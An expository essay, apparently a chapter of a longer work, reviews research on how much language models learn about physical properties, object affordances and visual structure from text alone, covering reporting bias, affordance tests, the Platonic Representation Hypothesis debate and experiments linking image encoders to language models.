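Writers have little reason to say that a banana is yellow, and even less to say that a person is larger than a shoe. But they constantly describe what people do with things, and many verbs imply something about the relative sizes of the things involved. Suppose a learner knows that houses are larger than people and often reads that people enter houses. It can guess that whatever enters something is usually smaller than the thing it enters. When it reads that a ferret entered a burrow, it can infer that the ferret is smaller than the burrow, even if no text compares the two. Each size comparison it infers also gives it more evidence about other verbs that connect the same two things.

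Verbs such as "carry" and "lift" do the same for weight, with exceptions such as ants, which can carry more than their own weight. A learner mostly gets an order from all this. It can work out that a suitcase is lighter than a car without knowing how many kilograms either weighs, unless it has read that somewhere. This fits the semantic projections described earlier, which imperfectly recovered the order of animals by size from simple word embeddings.

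Position is harder to learn from text. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied the captions that vision-language models learn from. Someone who photographs two pets will write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog", because the second caption suggests that the arrangement matters. They estimate that only 0.1 per cent of captions in LAION, a very large set of captioned web images, actually describe where one thing is in relation to another, while the word "black" appears in 3.2 per cent. Captions also tend to leave out how many things there are, what is absent, and what happens before or after.

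According to Kamath and colleagues, this omission harms models more than leaving out that bananas are yellow. Black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other. "Before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so learning one doesn't help much with the other. On tests of these four skills, open-source models scored on average 54 points below people. Larger models and more captions didn't solve the problem, but collecting captions with instructions that asked for the missing information helped.

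These models learned from images as well as words, so the scores aren't evidence about text-only learners. Text-only learners are also trained on novels, repair manuals and accident reports, where it often matters what is on the left and what happened next. The captions do show that more text of the same kind won't fill a gap if all its writers leave out the same thing.

### Drying your feet with a shirt

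Knowing what an object is like is different from knowing what one can do with it. The psychologist James Gibson used the term *affordances* for the actions an object makes possible for a given body. A chair affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant.

Text covers the usual affordances of objects well. Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, define affordances as the actions people take with an object, such as wearing, lacing up and kicking off boots. People write about these actions often, and BERT came close to human performance at predicting them from an object's name. But people can also judge uses they have never seen or read about. For example, few people have tried to chisel ice off a windscreen with a golf club or a ham sandwich, yet everyone knows the golf club would work better.

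Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, used this to challenge the idea that word statistics can explain meaning. In one of their stories, Erik wades barefoot in a lake and then, depending on the version, dries his feet with his towel, his shirt or his glasses. They chose the objects so that Latent Semantic Analysis, an early method for making word embeddings, rated the shirt and the glasses as equally unrelated to the rest of the story. People easily saw that the shirt would work and the glasses would not. Glenberg and Robertson argued that symbols with no tie to perception or action can't, even in principle, capture the meaning of a new situation.

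The experiment's choice of objects guaranteed that Latent Semantic Analysis would fail. The result therefore shows that people use something this method lacks, but it leaves open whether another learner could find the difference in text.

*Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and four others, 2022) repeated the experiment with newer models. It measured *surprisal*, which is −log₂ of the probability a model gives a word. A probability of 1/8 gives a surprisal of 3, and a probability of 1/1024 gives 10. If a model has learned what shirts and glasses can do, "glasses" should have a higher surprisal than "shirt".

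BERT and RoBERTa showed no reliable difference between possible and impossible uses. For GPT-3, which learned only from text, surprisal was reliably higher for the impossible uses. This refutes the claim that word patterns contain no information about new uses. But GPT-3 did not match people. Jones and colleagues asked 123 students to rate how sensible the sentences were. GPT-3's surprisal explained 13 per cent of the variation in their ratings of possible and impossible uses, while whether a use was possible explained 34 per cent. Students also rated the towel as more sensible than the shirt, a difference that did not appear in GPT-3's surprisal.

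Jones and colleagues leave open whether the gap comes from GPT-3's lack of a body. It could also come from too little training data, or from having no way to reason in steps before answering. They mention one result that points towards perception. In 2012, Johns and Jones combined word statistics with people's ratings of what things are like, and reproduced the human order of towel, shirt and glasses. The missing information may well have been perceptual, but ratings are words and numbers too, so a learner could in principle get them without a body. Jones and colleagues also used only 18 stories, and surprisal is an indirect measure. A model can give a sensible sentence a low probability because people rarely phrase things that way.

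### Saucepans instead of hammers

Later experiments asked models which object they would use for a task. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote 20 problems in which the usual tool is missing. For example, the solver might have to choose a saucepan over a screwdriver to hammer in a nail. The screwdriver is a tempting wrong answer because people use it, and write about it, alongside hammers. Each problem included two tempting wrong answers like this, along with an unrelated object that would work and another object that was plainly useless.

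The 100 human participants chose correctly about 86 per cent of the time. When OpenAI's GPT-4o had to name an object immediately, it scored 12 to 14 points lower. When prompted to evaluate each object separately before choosing, it reached 85 per cent, about the same as people. GPT-3.5 scored 47 points below people on average. In a second experiment with five more objects to choose from, people and models both did worse, but GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored well above chance.

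GPT-4o did better when instructed to evaluate each object, even though the instruction contains no facts about saucepans. It must already have had the relevant information, that saucepans are heavy, hard and flat, and needed the extra steps to apply it. It is less clear whether it learned this from text, because it was also trained on images. The study is therefore better evidence of how models use physical knowledge than of where they got it. People may also reach their answers differently, since 65 per cent of the participants said they had pictured the objects.

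When a test names an object, it is unclear how much of a model's answer comes from memory. A model that knows "knife" can retrieve "cutting" without considering sharp edges. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes the names. In its version of Twenty Questions, a model sees eight possible uses and has to find the one that fits a hidden object. It may ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface, but not what the object is. The test excludes objects that work by a hidden mechanism, such as microwaves, because their outward appearance doesn't reveal their use.

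The best of 15 models won 45.9 per cent of 1,009 games, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected from random guessing. People who played some of the same games did about 20 points better than the best model. Some of the 15 models take images, such as GPT-5, and others are text-only, such as the smaller Llama 3.1 model.

To find out where the models went wrong, Jiang and colleagues measured how much each question narrowed the possibilities. They took ten typical objects for every use and counted how many still fitted the answers so far, which gives each use a share p of the remaining objects. The information gained from one question is

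IG = Σ p(new) × log₂(p(new) / p(old))

Suppose only four uses remain: cutting, wiping, holding water and propping a door open. Each has ten objects, so each has a share of 0.25. The model asks whether the object is soft. If the answer is yes, and nine of the wiping objects and one of the water-holding objects still fit, the information gain is 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.25) = 1.53 bits. Asking whether the object is larger than a grain of rice would gain nothing, because the answer is yes for all 40. Models repeatedly asked questions like this last one as the game went on.

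Part of the gap therefore comes from poor questioning rather than poor knowledge of objects. But good questioning alone wasn't enough. A program that used the same typical objects, and always chose the question expected to narrow down the eight uses most, won only 51.2 per cent of the games.

Jiang and colleagues also had Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, a small model by current standards, write rules for each use, such as that the object must be metal and have a pointed part. The model based the rules on existing collections of everyday facts and checked them against examples. Adding the rules to the prompt raised the scores of open models by up to 15.2 points. So at least some of what the players lacked was available in written form, and a language model could put it together given time in advance.

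The same Qwen3 model answered the players' questions about the hidden objects, using a list of each object's properties. Its answers agreed with human judgments on 98 per cent of questions about material, 96 per cent about shape, 88 per cent about surface and 85 per cent about size. Most of its size errors came in close comparisons, where a learner should struggle if it has mostly learned from text how objects rank by size. Qwen3's errors don't explain the players' low scores, since replacing it with GPT-5 changed their success rates by at most 2.6 points.

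### Where is the coin?

When a model predicts what will happen, it also matters whether it remembered the answer or worked it out. In PIQA, a widely used test from 2020, the model is given an everyday goal and must pick which of two methods would achieve it. A model trained on thousands of household tips may have already seen the right method, so a high score doesn't show how much it worked out for itself.

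Many texts describe what happens when a glass falls on tiles, but a learner may have to work out the result of a less familiar sequence of events. If someone drops a coin into an open box, turns the box upside down over a bed and carries the box to the kitchen, the coin should be on the bed. The facts needed to work this out are common knowledge, but the learner has to apply them in order and keep track of the coin. A learner that relied on which things usually occur together would put the coin in the kitchen, because things in a box normally move with the box.

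Predicting the next word is poor preparation for telling impossible events from unlikely ones, because both are rare in text. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) observes that reporting bias also blurs the difference between likely and unlikely events, since newsworthy events are mentioned disproportionately often, and that models only partly overcome this. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that the probabilities language models give to sentences still do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. This result concerns raw probabilities, and a model that reasons before it answers might reject an impossible event even if it had given that event a fairly high probability.

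Newer models still make mistakes on questions that people find trivial. *BrainBench* (2026) consists of 100 brainteasers in 20 categories, each aimed at a particular kind of error in common-sense reasoning. The best of eight leading models scored 80.3 per cent in early 2026, and the hardest categories averaged 40 per cent. The paper attributes the errors to shortcuts that usually work but fail on these questions, rather than to missing knowledge. The scores are only a rough guide to physical reasoning because the questions cover common sense in general. Models have also improved since. Most leading models of that period took images too, so a lack of pictures is unlikely to explain the errors.

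*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a 2026 survey, is more pessimistic about text. It argues that failures of physical reasoning largely reflect the limits of text, because understanding language can't guarantee physical insight. The weaknesses it reports in formal physics are in o1 and o3-mini, which newer models have long since overtaken. One remedy it suggests is to have models reason step by step. When that works, as it did for GPT-4o and the missing tools, the prompt has supplied no new facts about the world, so the limits of text can't have caused the failure. The survey's argument is stronger for failures that remain after a model has had every chance to reason, and for facts that nobody has written down in any form.

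### Cracking an egg

Practical skill involves many such facts. A recipe may tell the cook to crack an egg on the rim of a bowl without mentioning how hard to hit it, how quickly to stop, or how the shell feels just before it gives way under the thumbs. Most readers have cracked eggs before, and the rest will learn with practice. Gordon and Van Durme point out that people learn some things through physical contact with the world before they learn to speak, such as that you can't grab something out of reach. Writers are least likely to think of explaining these things.

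More careful writing could fill part of the gap. If an engineer measured the force that breaks an average egg and published it in newtons, a text-only learner could know that force more precisely than any cook does. But a particular egg may have a thinner shell, which a cook adjusts to by feel within a fraction of a second. Text can at best provide a rule in advance, such as "ease off when the shell starts to give", which is useful only to someone who can detect the shell giving.

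The right movement also depends on the body making it. Instructions written for human thumbs don't specify how tightly a robot with a two-fingered metal gripper should hold an egg. A language model can still help by planning to fetch the bowl before cracking the egg, or by suggesting another object with a sharp, rigid edge when there is no knife. But carrying out the plan requires information about where the egg is now and how the robot's gripper responds, which has to come from cameras, other sensors and data from actual movements.

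Some of what text leaves out can be learned through practice, without any language. In *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations*, Merullo, Ebert and colleagues (2022) train neural networks to predict sequences of events involving objects in a simulated three-dimensional space, much as a language model learns to predict sequences of words. Although the training included no descriptions of what the objects can do, the networks learned to represent these affordances. But simulated objects have only the physical properties that programmers give them, so a network trained this way would still need experience with real eggs to learn how a shell feels.

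Text-only models scored poorly at rating bodily actions in the tests described earlier. Better ratings would not amount to skill either, because a model could learn to rate perfectly how much an action involves the hands or the legs without gaining any ability to perform it.

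## Do models of text and models of images organise the world in the same way?

Models trained only on images and models trained only on text represent partly the same things as similar. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that this happens because photographs and sentences both come from one world, so models that become good enough at handling either should end up with the same statistical representation of it. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real things only by their shadows. On this view, images and text are two sets of shadows, and as neural networks grow and learn from more data, they converge on a description of what casts them.

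If this is right, a model trained on enough text would organise the world in the same way as one trained on enough photographs. The text model still couldn't take a photograph as input, as Huh and colleagues point out, but little would be missing from its internal picture of the world.

They expect convergence partly because few ways of representing the world work well for many tasks at once, so models that do more tasks have fewer options. Larger models are also more likely to find the best of these options, and neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions.

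### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues compared which items the models treat as alike, as representational similarity analysis does, but looked only at each item's nearest neighbours. They gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to image models and the captions to language models. For each item, they found the ten other items that each model placed closest to it, and calculated what share of the neighbours the two models had in common. The final score is the average over all items:

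score = (1/n) × Σ |image neighbours of item i ∩ text neighbours of item i| / k

Here n is the number of items, k is the number of neighbours on each list, and the vertical bars count the neighbours that appear on both lists. Suppose one item is a captioned photograph of a lighthouse, and k is 5. These neighbours are invented:

| Image model | Language model |
|---|---|
| windmill | harbour |
| factory chimney | windmill |
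| church tower | lifeboat |
| sea cliff | fishing village |
| water tower | sea cliff |

The windmill and the sea cliff are on both lists, so the lighthouse scores 2/5 = 0.4. Most of the image model's neighbours are tall and narrow, while most of the language model's are things people write about alongside lighthouses. The score doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours, how close they are, or anything outside the two lists.

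Huh and colleagues first tried a measure that uses every pair of items, but it showed only a very weak trend. They preferred a measure based on nearest neighbours because it may not matter whether two models agree on how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

On the nearest-neighbour measure, language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with image models. The highest score was 0.16, meaning the two models shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of 10. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1), or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and the maximum score of 1 is noise or real disagreement.

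### A world where convergence is certain

Huh and colleagues also prove that some learners would converge in a simplified world. In this world, every event produces exactly one image and exactly one piece of text. The learners practise distinguishing pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. After enough training, the similarity that such a learner assigns to two observations, a and b, is, apart from a constant:

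log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each observation, and P(a, b) is the probability of finding them close together. Suppose snow has a probability of 0.1, a sledge 0.02, and the pair 0.01. The ratio is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.02) = 5, so the pair is five times as common as it would be by chance. Each event produces one image and one piece of text, so these probabilities are the same for pictures of snow and sledges as for the words, and both learners arrive at log 5.

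Real descriptions don't match events one to one. If writers use "snow" for both fresh powder and grey slush, the text has one set of probabilities where the images have two, and the proof no longer applies. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that how much information text and images share may limit how far models can agree. In line with this, they found that language models agreed more with image models when captions were more detailed.

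They also tried the idea on colours, arranging them by how often they occur near each other in small photographs. The result roughly matches both human colour perception and the arrangement that Abdou and colleagues found in text-only models. Colour suits the hypothesis well because what makes two colours appear together in a picture often makes people write about them together too.

### Telling a text-only model to "see"

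Later work found that agreement depends on what a language model is asked to do. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained only on text, with DINOv2, trained only on images, and BEATs, trained only on sounds. Huh and colleagues had recorded a language model's activations as it processed a caption. Wang and colleagues instead had the model write a continuation of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and averaged its activations over that text. This alone increased agreement with both the image and sound models.

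Wang and colleagues then told the largest model to imagine seeing or hearing what the caption described. "See" increased its agreement with DINOv2 and reduced its agreement with BEATs, while "hear" did the opposite. This happened only when the model generated text. When they measured the activations for the caption alone, adding the instruction reduced agreement.

One caption described nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice wrapped in an omelette. Without the instruction to imagine seeing the dish, the model wrote mainly about where people eat it, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a Korean–Chinese cultural centre. With the instruction, the model described the rice, the omelette and possible toppings. The neighbours then included filled pancakes and spaghetti, which were also among the image model's neighbours for the photograph.

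Wang and colleagues checked whether any sensory language would have the same effect. When they had the generated text rewritten to keep the events but drop the sensory words, agreement with both DINOv2 and BEATs fell. Adding ten random visual words to each caption also reduced agreement with DINOv2, and replacing the caption with random visual words reduced it further. So agreement depends on the text having sensory details that suit the item.

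The instruction can also make the neighbours worse, as it did for the caption "MOLA map of Suess". MOLA is an instrument that measured the height of the Martian surface. Without the instruction, the model generated text explaining this, and the neighbours included other pictures of Mars. With the instruction to imagine seeing the map, it generated speculation about Narnia and Dr. Seuss.

Wang and colleagues argue that language models can learn perceptually grounded representations from text, and that a prompt can bring them out. A more modest explanation also fits their results. When a model describes how a dish looks, its text will resemble its descriptions of similar-looking dishes, so the dish's neighbours in its representations will be more like those in an image model's. Even then, the model must already have learned what the dish looks like, since the word "see" in the prompt contains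 no information about the dish. Chlapanis and colleagues similarly found that models could give sensory information about words when asked but seldom used it in free answers.

Wang and colleagues tested whether an instruction to imagine seeing the scene improves a text-only model's answers. They had a vision-language model write captions for images, then had the text-only Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters answer yes-or-no questions about the images from the captions. The instruction raised accuracy from 64.78 to 67.14 per cent, or 55 more correct answers out of 2,334. It did not help with questions that mainly needed reasoning, such as calculation and translation. The gain is statistically reliable but small compared with the changes in nearest neighbours, and the facts about each scene came from a model that had received the image.

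### Does the agreement come from model size?

Some measures of agreement rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. Larger models usually have longer lists of activations, which raises some scores by chance. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two models with 24 and 40 layers have 960 pairs of layers to compare, and the more pairs there are, the more likely it is that one scores high by chance.

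Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images. They repeated the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers, and took a threshold that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is

(original score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or 0 if the original score is below the threshold. With an original score of 0.16 and an invented threshold of 0.02, it would be 0.14 / 0.98 = 0.143.

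Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of language and image models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure that uses every pair of items, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart items are.

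Two later papers partly support this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that the trend weakens as the test requires distances to match more closely. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) leaves open whether the wider trend, convergence of the whole arrangement, has gone. With data prepared as Huh and colleagues had done, more capable language models still tended to score higher on a corrected measure that uses every pair.

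### More lighthouses

Two models can also share nearest neighbours because a small collection contains no closer matches. Among 1,024 items there may be only one lighthouse, in which case its nearest neighbour in both models may be something like a windmill. Among millions, the nearest neighbours in the image model can be other lighthouses photographed from the same angle, while those in the language model can be captions about the same lighthouse photographed from any angle. Both sets are closer matches than the windmill, but they may not overlap at all.

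Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by searching for the neighbours of the same 1,024 Wikipedia items in much larger collections. The table shows the agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLlama, a language model with 3 billion parameters.

| Neighbours compared | Among 1,024 items | Among 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Nearest 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

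A larger collection makes the test stricter, so the score of any two models that agree imperfectly should fall somewhat. But two language models or two image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the stricter test can't explain all of the drop.

Agreement between text and images stayed stable as the collection grew when Koepke and colleagues always compared the nearest 1 per cent of items. For 15 million items, that means 150,000 neighbours, enough to include a broad category such as buildings by the sea. The original study compared ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1 per cent, so it was measuring agreement about broad categories, as was the corrected nearest-neighbour score of Gröger and colleagues.

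Perhaps short captions leave out the details that would distinguish one lighthouse from another. To test this, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into categories, with generated captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased agreement between language and image models at first, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Language models agreed closely with one another about fine differences between the captions, and image models did the same for the photographs. Koepke and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model represent fine detail but organise it differently. However, even 500 words can't record everything in a photograph, so missing information may still explain part of the gap.

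It is less clear how much of the disagreement lies within categories. When Koepke and colleagues used representational similarity analysis on the whole collection, text and image models agreed 51 to 58 per cent as much as two image models did. Within single categories, they agreed 77 to 85 per cent as much. Between the averages of different categories, the correlation between text and image models was 0.79, about 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models. On these figures, relative to the agreement between image models, text and image models agree about as well within categories as between categories.

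Another of their tests separates coarse from fine structure more clearly. When they kept only the three strongest patterns of variation in each model's activations, agreement between text and image models was 0.75. Adding the weaker patterns, which carry finer distinctions, reduced it to 0.55, while agreement between image models stayed level. The drop was smaller when they replaced the items in each category with their average, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from differences within categories.

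### What pictures and captions leave out

A picture and its caption may each contain information that the other lacks. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that this prevents models of text and models of images from fully converging at any scale. They give the example of a picture filled with a single colour. If the caption says only "green", no model can work out the exact shade from it.

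A caption could give the shade as a colour code, and Koepke and colleagues note that one could write out a whole image as numbers. But people don't usually describe pictures this way, so the missing information is largely another case of reporting bias.

Gideoni and colleagues illustrate the problem with captioned photographs. Two pictures of small birds on branches had a similarity of −0.06, but their captions had a similarity of 0.97. In another pair, the pictures had a similarity of 0.96 and the captions only 0.44, because one caption mentioned red double-decker buses and the other an old building with a spire. Picture and caption similarity differed by more than 0.4 in about 2 per cent of pairs.

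Across all pairs, an image model's similarities typically differed from a text model's by 3.3 times as much as two text models' similarities differed from each other. On the same measure, two image models, DINOv3 and the image part of CLIP, differed by 10.9 times as much as the two text models. Part of the result must therefore come from how each model's similarities are spread out, which makes the 3.3 figure a poor guide to what text and images share.

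Their second test uses analogies. In many word embeddings, the step from "queen" to "king" is about the same as the step from "woman" to "man":

king − queen ≈ man − woman

If a linear map (one that preserves sums and differences) could translate every word's representation exactly into the corresponding image representation, any analogy that held exactly among the words would also hold among the images. Gideoni and colleagues collected pictures for 746 concepts and tested 15,455 analogies. The right answer was among the top ten answers more than 75 per cent of the time for every text model, but less than 45 per cent of the time for every image model.

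Most real analogies hold only approximately, so this is evidence against a perfect translation, but a useful one may still be possible. The analogies also came from research on words, and many involve countries and cities. A few photographs of Paris and France don't show that Paris is the capital. The test therefore identifies relations that are easier to learn from text than from pictures, and provides less evidence about what text leaves out.

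In a more practical test, Gideoni and colleagues connected an image model to a language model by training them on captioned images that excluded a few things, such as zebras and pizzas, which each model had already learned separately. If the two models had organised the world in the same way, the connection should also have worked for the excluded things. The largest combined model named them in only 21.5 per cent of test images, compared with 87.3 per cent when the training had included them. Gideoni and colleagues reject full convergence but accept that partial agreement probably exists.

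### Better captions, better agreement

Whether agreement still increases as language models improve depends on the captions. Koepke and colleagues measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, and found that newer language models no longer followed the original trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026), using 21 language models and several sets of captions. A model's score on a broad knowledge test correlated with its agreement with DINOv3 at 0.46 for the short, untidy Wikipedia captions and at 0.66 for detailed captions written by people.

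Caption length doesn't explain this difference. Herbst and colleagues shortened the detailed captions to about a tenth of their length, and the correlation was still 0.59. They suggest that the correlation depends on how clearly a caption describes the picture. Agreement was also related to performance on science questions, but not reliably to performance on mathematics problems, as one would expect if agreement reflects knowledge of everyday things more than general ability.

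Overall agreement remained limited, at just above 0.3 for the best pairs of text and image models on clear captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models that take the same kind of input. Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, as the original study had, so their results show that the trend for broad categories continues but don't overturn the finding that agreement about close neighbours collapses in a much larger collection.

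Agreement between text and image models may depend on the training method as well as on captions. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) study models that learn to match two observations of the same scene, such as two descriptions of one photograph. They prove that, under certain conditions, such models trained separately on text and images learn the same arrangement apart from a rotation. In their experiments, next-word prediction needed 42 times as many training samples as this method to reach the same agreement with an image model. Their text model, with 109 million parameters, agreed with image models more closely than any of the language models they tested did, including ones with up to 72 billion parameters.

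This suggests that predicting the next word is an inefficient way to reach such agreement, but is weaker evidence about what ordinary writing contains. According to *플라토닉 표현 정리* (2026), a summary of the work posted on a Korean developers' forum, an image-captioning model generated most of the training text. Its captions describe what is visible far more consistently than people do.

### What agreement does and doesn't show

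The results support a modest version of the hypothesis, that models trained separately on text and on images learn similar broad categories. Better language models tend to match image models more closely when the captions describe the pictures well. There is much less support for the claim that all such models are approaching one complete arrangement of the world, including its distances and fine distinctions.

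Evidence from language models alone can't establish the stronger claim. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, took one language model's activations for "France", rotated and rescaled them, and inserted them into another model in place of its activations for "Germany". When asked for the capital of Germany, the second model answered "Paris". Across 12 models, such transfers typically worked 41 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent when the replacement came from the same model. Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, presents this result as confirmation. It is impressive evidence that language models resemble one another, but the experiment didn't compare what models learn from text with what they learn from images.

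Strong agreement between text and image models would not show that they converge on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of different kinds of data come to resemble each other, but finds no good reason to think that they also converge on reality. Many of the photographs and sentences come from the internet, so both may share a reporting bias. If black sheep are overrepresented in photographs as well as in text, the two models could agree and both be wrong about how many sheep are white.

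Shared neighbours also don't show what a model has learned about the things it groups together. A model might place lemons next to limes because they look alike, taste alike or appear in the same recipes, and the score is the same in each case. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related objection that correlations between representations can't settle which of several possible things a representation refers to. Even if the structure of a whole language could settle that, a model can have the right neighbours for a lemon without being able to give its colour or weight.

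Two models can also disagree without either being wrong. A language model that places a lighthouse near a lifeboat has grouped them by purpose, and an image model that places it near a factory chimney has grouped them by shape. Either model could still contain the information that the other uses, so researchers have to test the language model on shape to find out whether it has learned the shape of a lighthouse.

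## What changes when a text-trained model is given images?

Giving images to a text-trained model mainly teaches it to connect pictures with what it has already learned from text. Its answers to text-only questions improve much less, if at all.

Most vision-language models have three parts. The image encoder, a network already trained on pictures, divides an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network called a projector converts each list into the format of the language model's word embeddings. The language model then takes in the converted lists as if they were words, along with any text, and predicts what comes next.

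Developers usually start by training only the projector. Given a photograph of a dog on a beach, the combined model predicts the words of the caption, and training adjusts the projector to improve the predictions. The encoder and the language model stay frozen, meaning their internal numbers don't change. In a second stage, developers often train the language model as well, using questions and answers about images.

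During the first stage, a frozen language model can't learn anything new about dogs. If it describes the photograph correctly, the projector must have converted the picture into something the model could already use. The simpler the projector and the less data it needs, the more the result depends on what the language model and the image encoder had already learned. Some of that knowledge comes from the encoder, though, and many encoders learned from captions too.

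### Joining two models with one linear map

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, tried a very simple projector. They connected several image encoders to GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters, through a linear map:

e = Wx

Here x is the encoder's list of numbers for one patch, e is the list that GPT-J receives, and W is a table of weights. For the BEIT encoder, x has 1,024 numbers and e has 4,096, so W has about 4.2 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-J. A map like this can rotate and stretch the encoder's arrangement of pictures, but it can't separate two pictures that the encoder represents identically.

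After training each map on captioned images, Merullo and colleagues had the combined models describe photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

| Encoder | What the encoder had learned from | Captions naming the right animal |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Images with captions | 59% |
| NF-ResNet | Images labelled by category | 43% |
| BEIT | Images alone | 13% |
| Untrained network | Nothing | 0.4% |

With BEIT as the image encoder, the model often mistook an animal for a similar one, such as a squirrel for a rabbit. On average, an animal and the one it was most often mistaken for shared 62 per cent of their listed properties, about the same as with the other two trained encoders. This fits the finding that text models and image models agree mostly about broad categories.

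BEIT's original training did not reward it for distinguishing similar animals that have different names. When Merullo and colleagues used a version further trained to classify images, the score on a standard measure of caption quality rose from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's 43.9. GPT-J was the same throughout, so the original encoder was the main obstacle.

Coarse visual information was not enough for answering questions about images. With four examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 31.7 per cent of questions correctly when given images through the BEIT encoder, and 37.0 per cent with no image at all. Captions can also make a model look more perceptive than it is. After writing "the beach", it may add a sandcastle because sandcastles often come next in text.

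Training the encoder and parts of the language model as well brought no consistent improvement. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) describes a similar system that keeps both models frozen and trains linear layers to map from images to text and from text to images.

### Recognising birds without the word "bird"

The captions in the GPT-J experiment included the names of things, so they could have taught the map which pictures go with which words. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test, withholding some of the words, in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*. They connected text-only Qwen3 models to the image-only encoder DINOv2, froze both, and trained a small projector on 23,250 pairs of an image and a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a koala in this image?" The questions named 1,216 specific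 kinds of thing but none of 53 broader categories, such as animals and birds. The researchers then asked the combined model about those categories, using new images.

They scored the answers with macro F1, which prevents a model from doing well by always giving the same answer. For each answer, "yes" or "no", the calculation is

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrongly given + missed)

and the final score is the average of the two. The test had 332 questions about mammals whose answer was yes and 149 whose answer was no. A model that always said yes would score 664 / 813 = 0.82 for "yes" and 0 for "no", an average of 0.41.

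The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest model (8 billion parameters), including scores from two versions of the experiment in which the training labels were wrong.

| Labels in training | Score on the withheld categories |
|---|---|
| Correct | 78.4 |
| Swapped within a category ("crow" for penguins) | 79.8 |
| Swapped across categories ("crow" for kayaks) | 50.0 |
| No training, always giving the more common answer | 39.2 |

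When trained with correct labels, the model could tell that a picture contained a bird even though no training picture had been labelled "bird". It must have learned from text that crows are birds. In tests with smaller models, Xu and colleagues replaced the language model with one whose weights were random. The resulting model still learned to recognise specific kinds of thing, but it was close to chance on broader categories when it had seen no examples labelled with them.

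When the labels were swapped, the model scored about as well as random guessing. If it had simply applied the rule "crows are birds", it would have said that kayaks labeled as crows were birds. The knowledge carried over only when the pictures within a category resembled one another. In a smaller experiment, Xu and colleagues exchanged the labels of whole categories, so that names of birds went with pictures of school supplies. The model scored 51.5, compared with 57.5 for correct labels, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

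It seems that the language model had learned from text which names belong together, such as that crows and cardinals are both birds, and that the encoder supplied the knowledge of which pictures belong together. The experiment doesn't show that the model had learned from text what birds look like, since pictures of school supplies worked nearly as well. Xu and colleagues also wanted to test whether a model could recognise "above" after learning only "below", but couldn't, because their models failed to learn spatial relations.

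### Which kinds of text prepare a model for images?

To find out which text prepares a model for images, researchers must control all the text the model is trained on. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 language models from scratch on chosen kinds of text. They then gave each model the same training with images, normally 1 million captioned images followed by 3.5 million instructions, about 2 million of which included images. They tested the resulting models on 16 sets of questions about images.

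In one group of runs, the amount of web text varied from none to 100 billion tokens. More text generally led to better answers about images, even though the training with images stayed the same. This is more direct evidence than the success of any single model that models learn something useful for vision from text.

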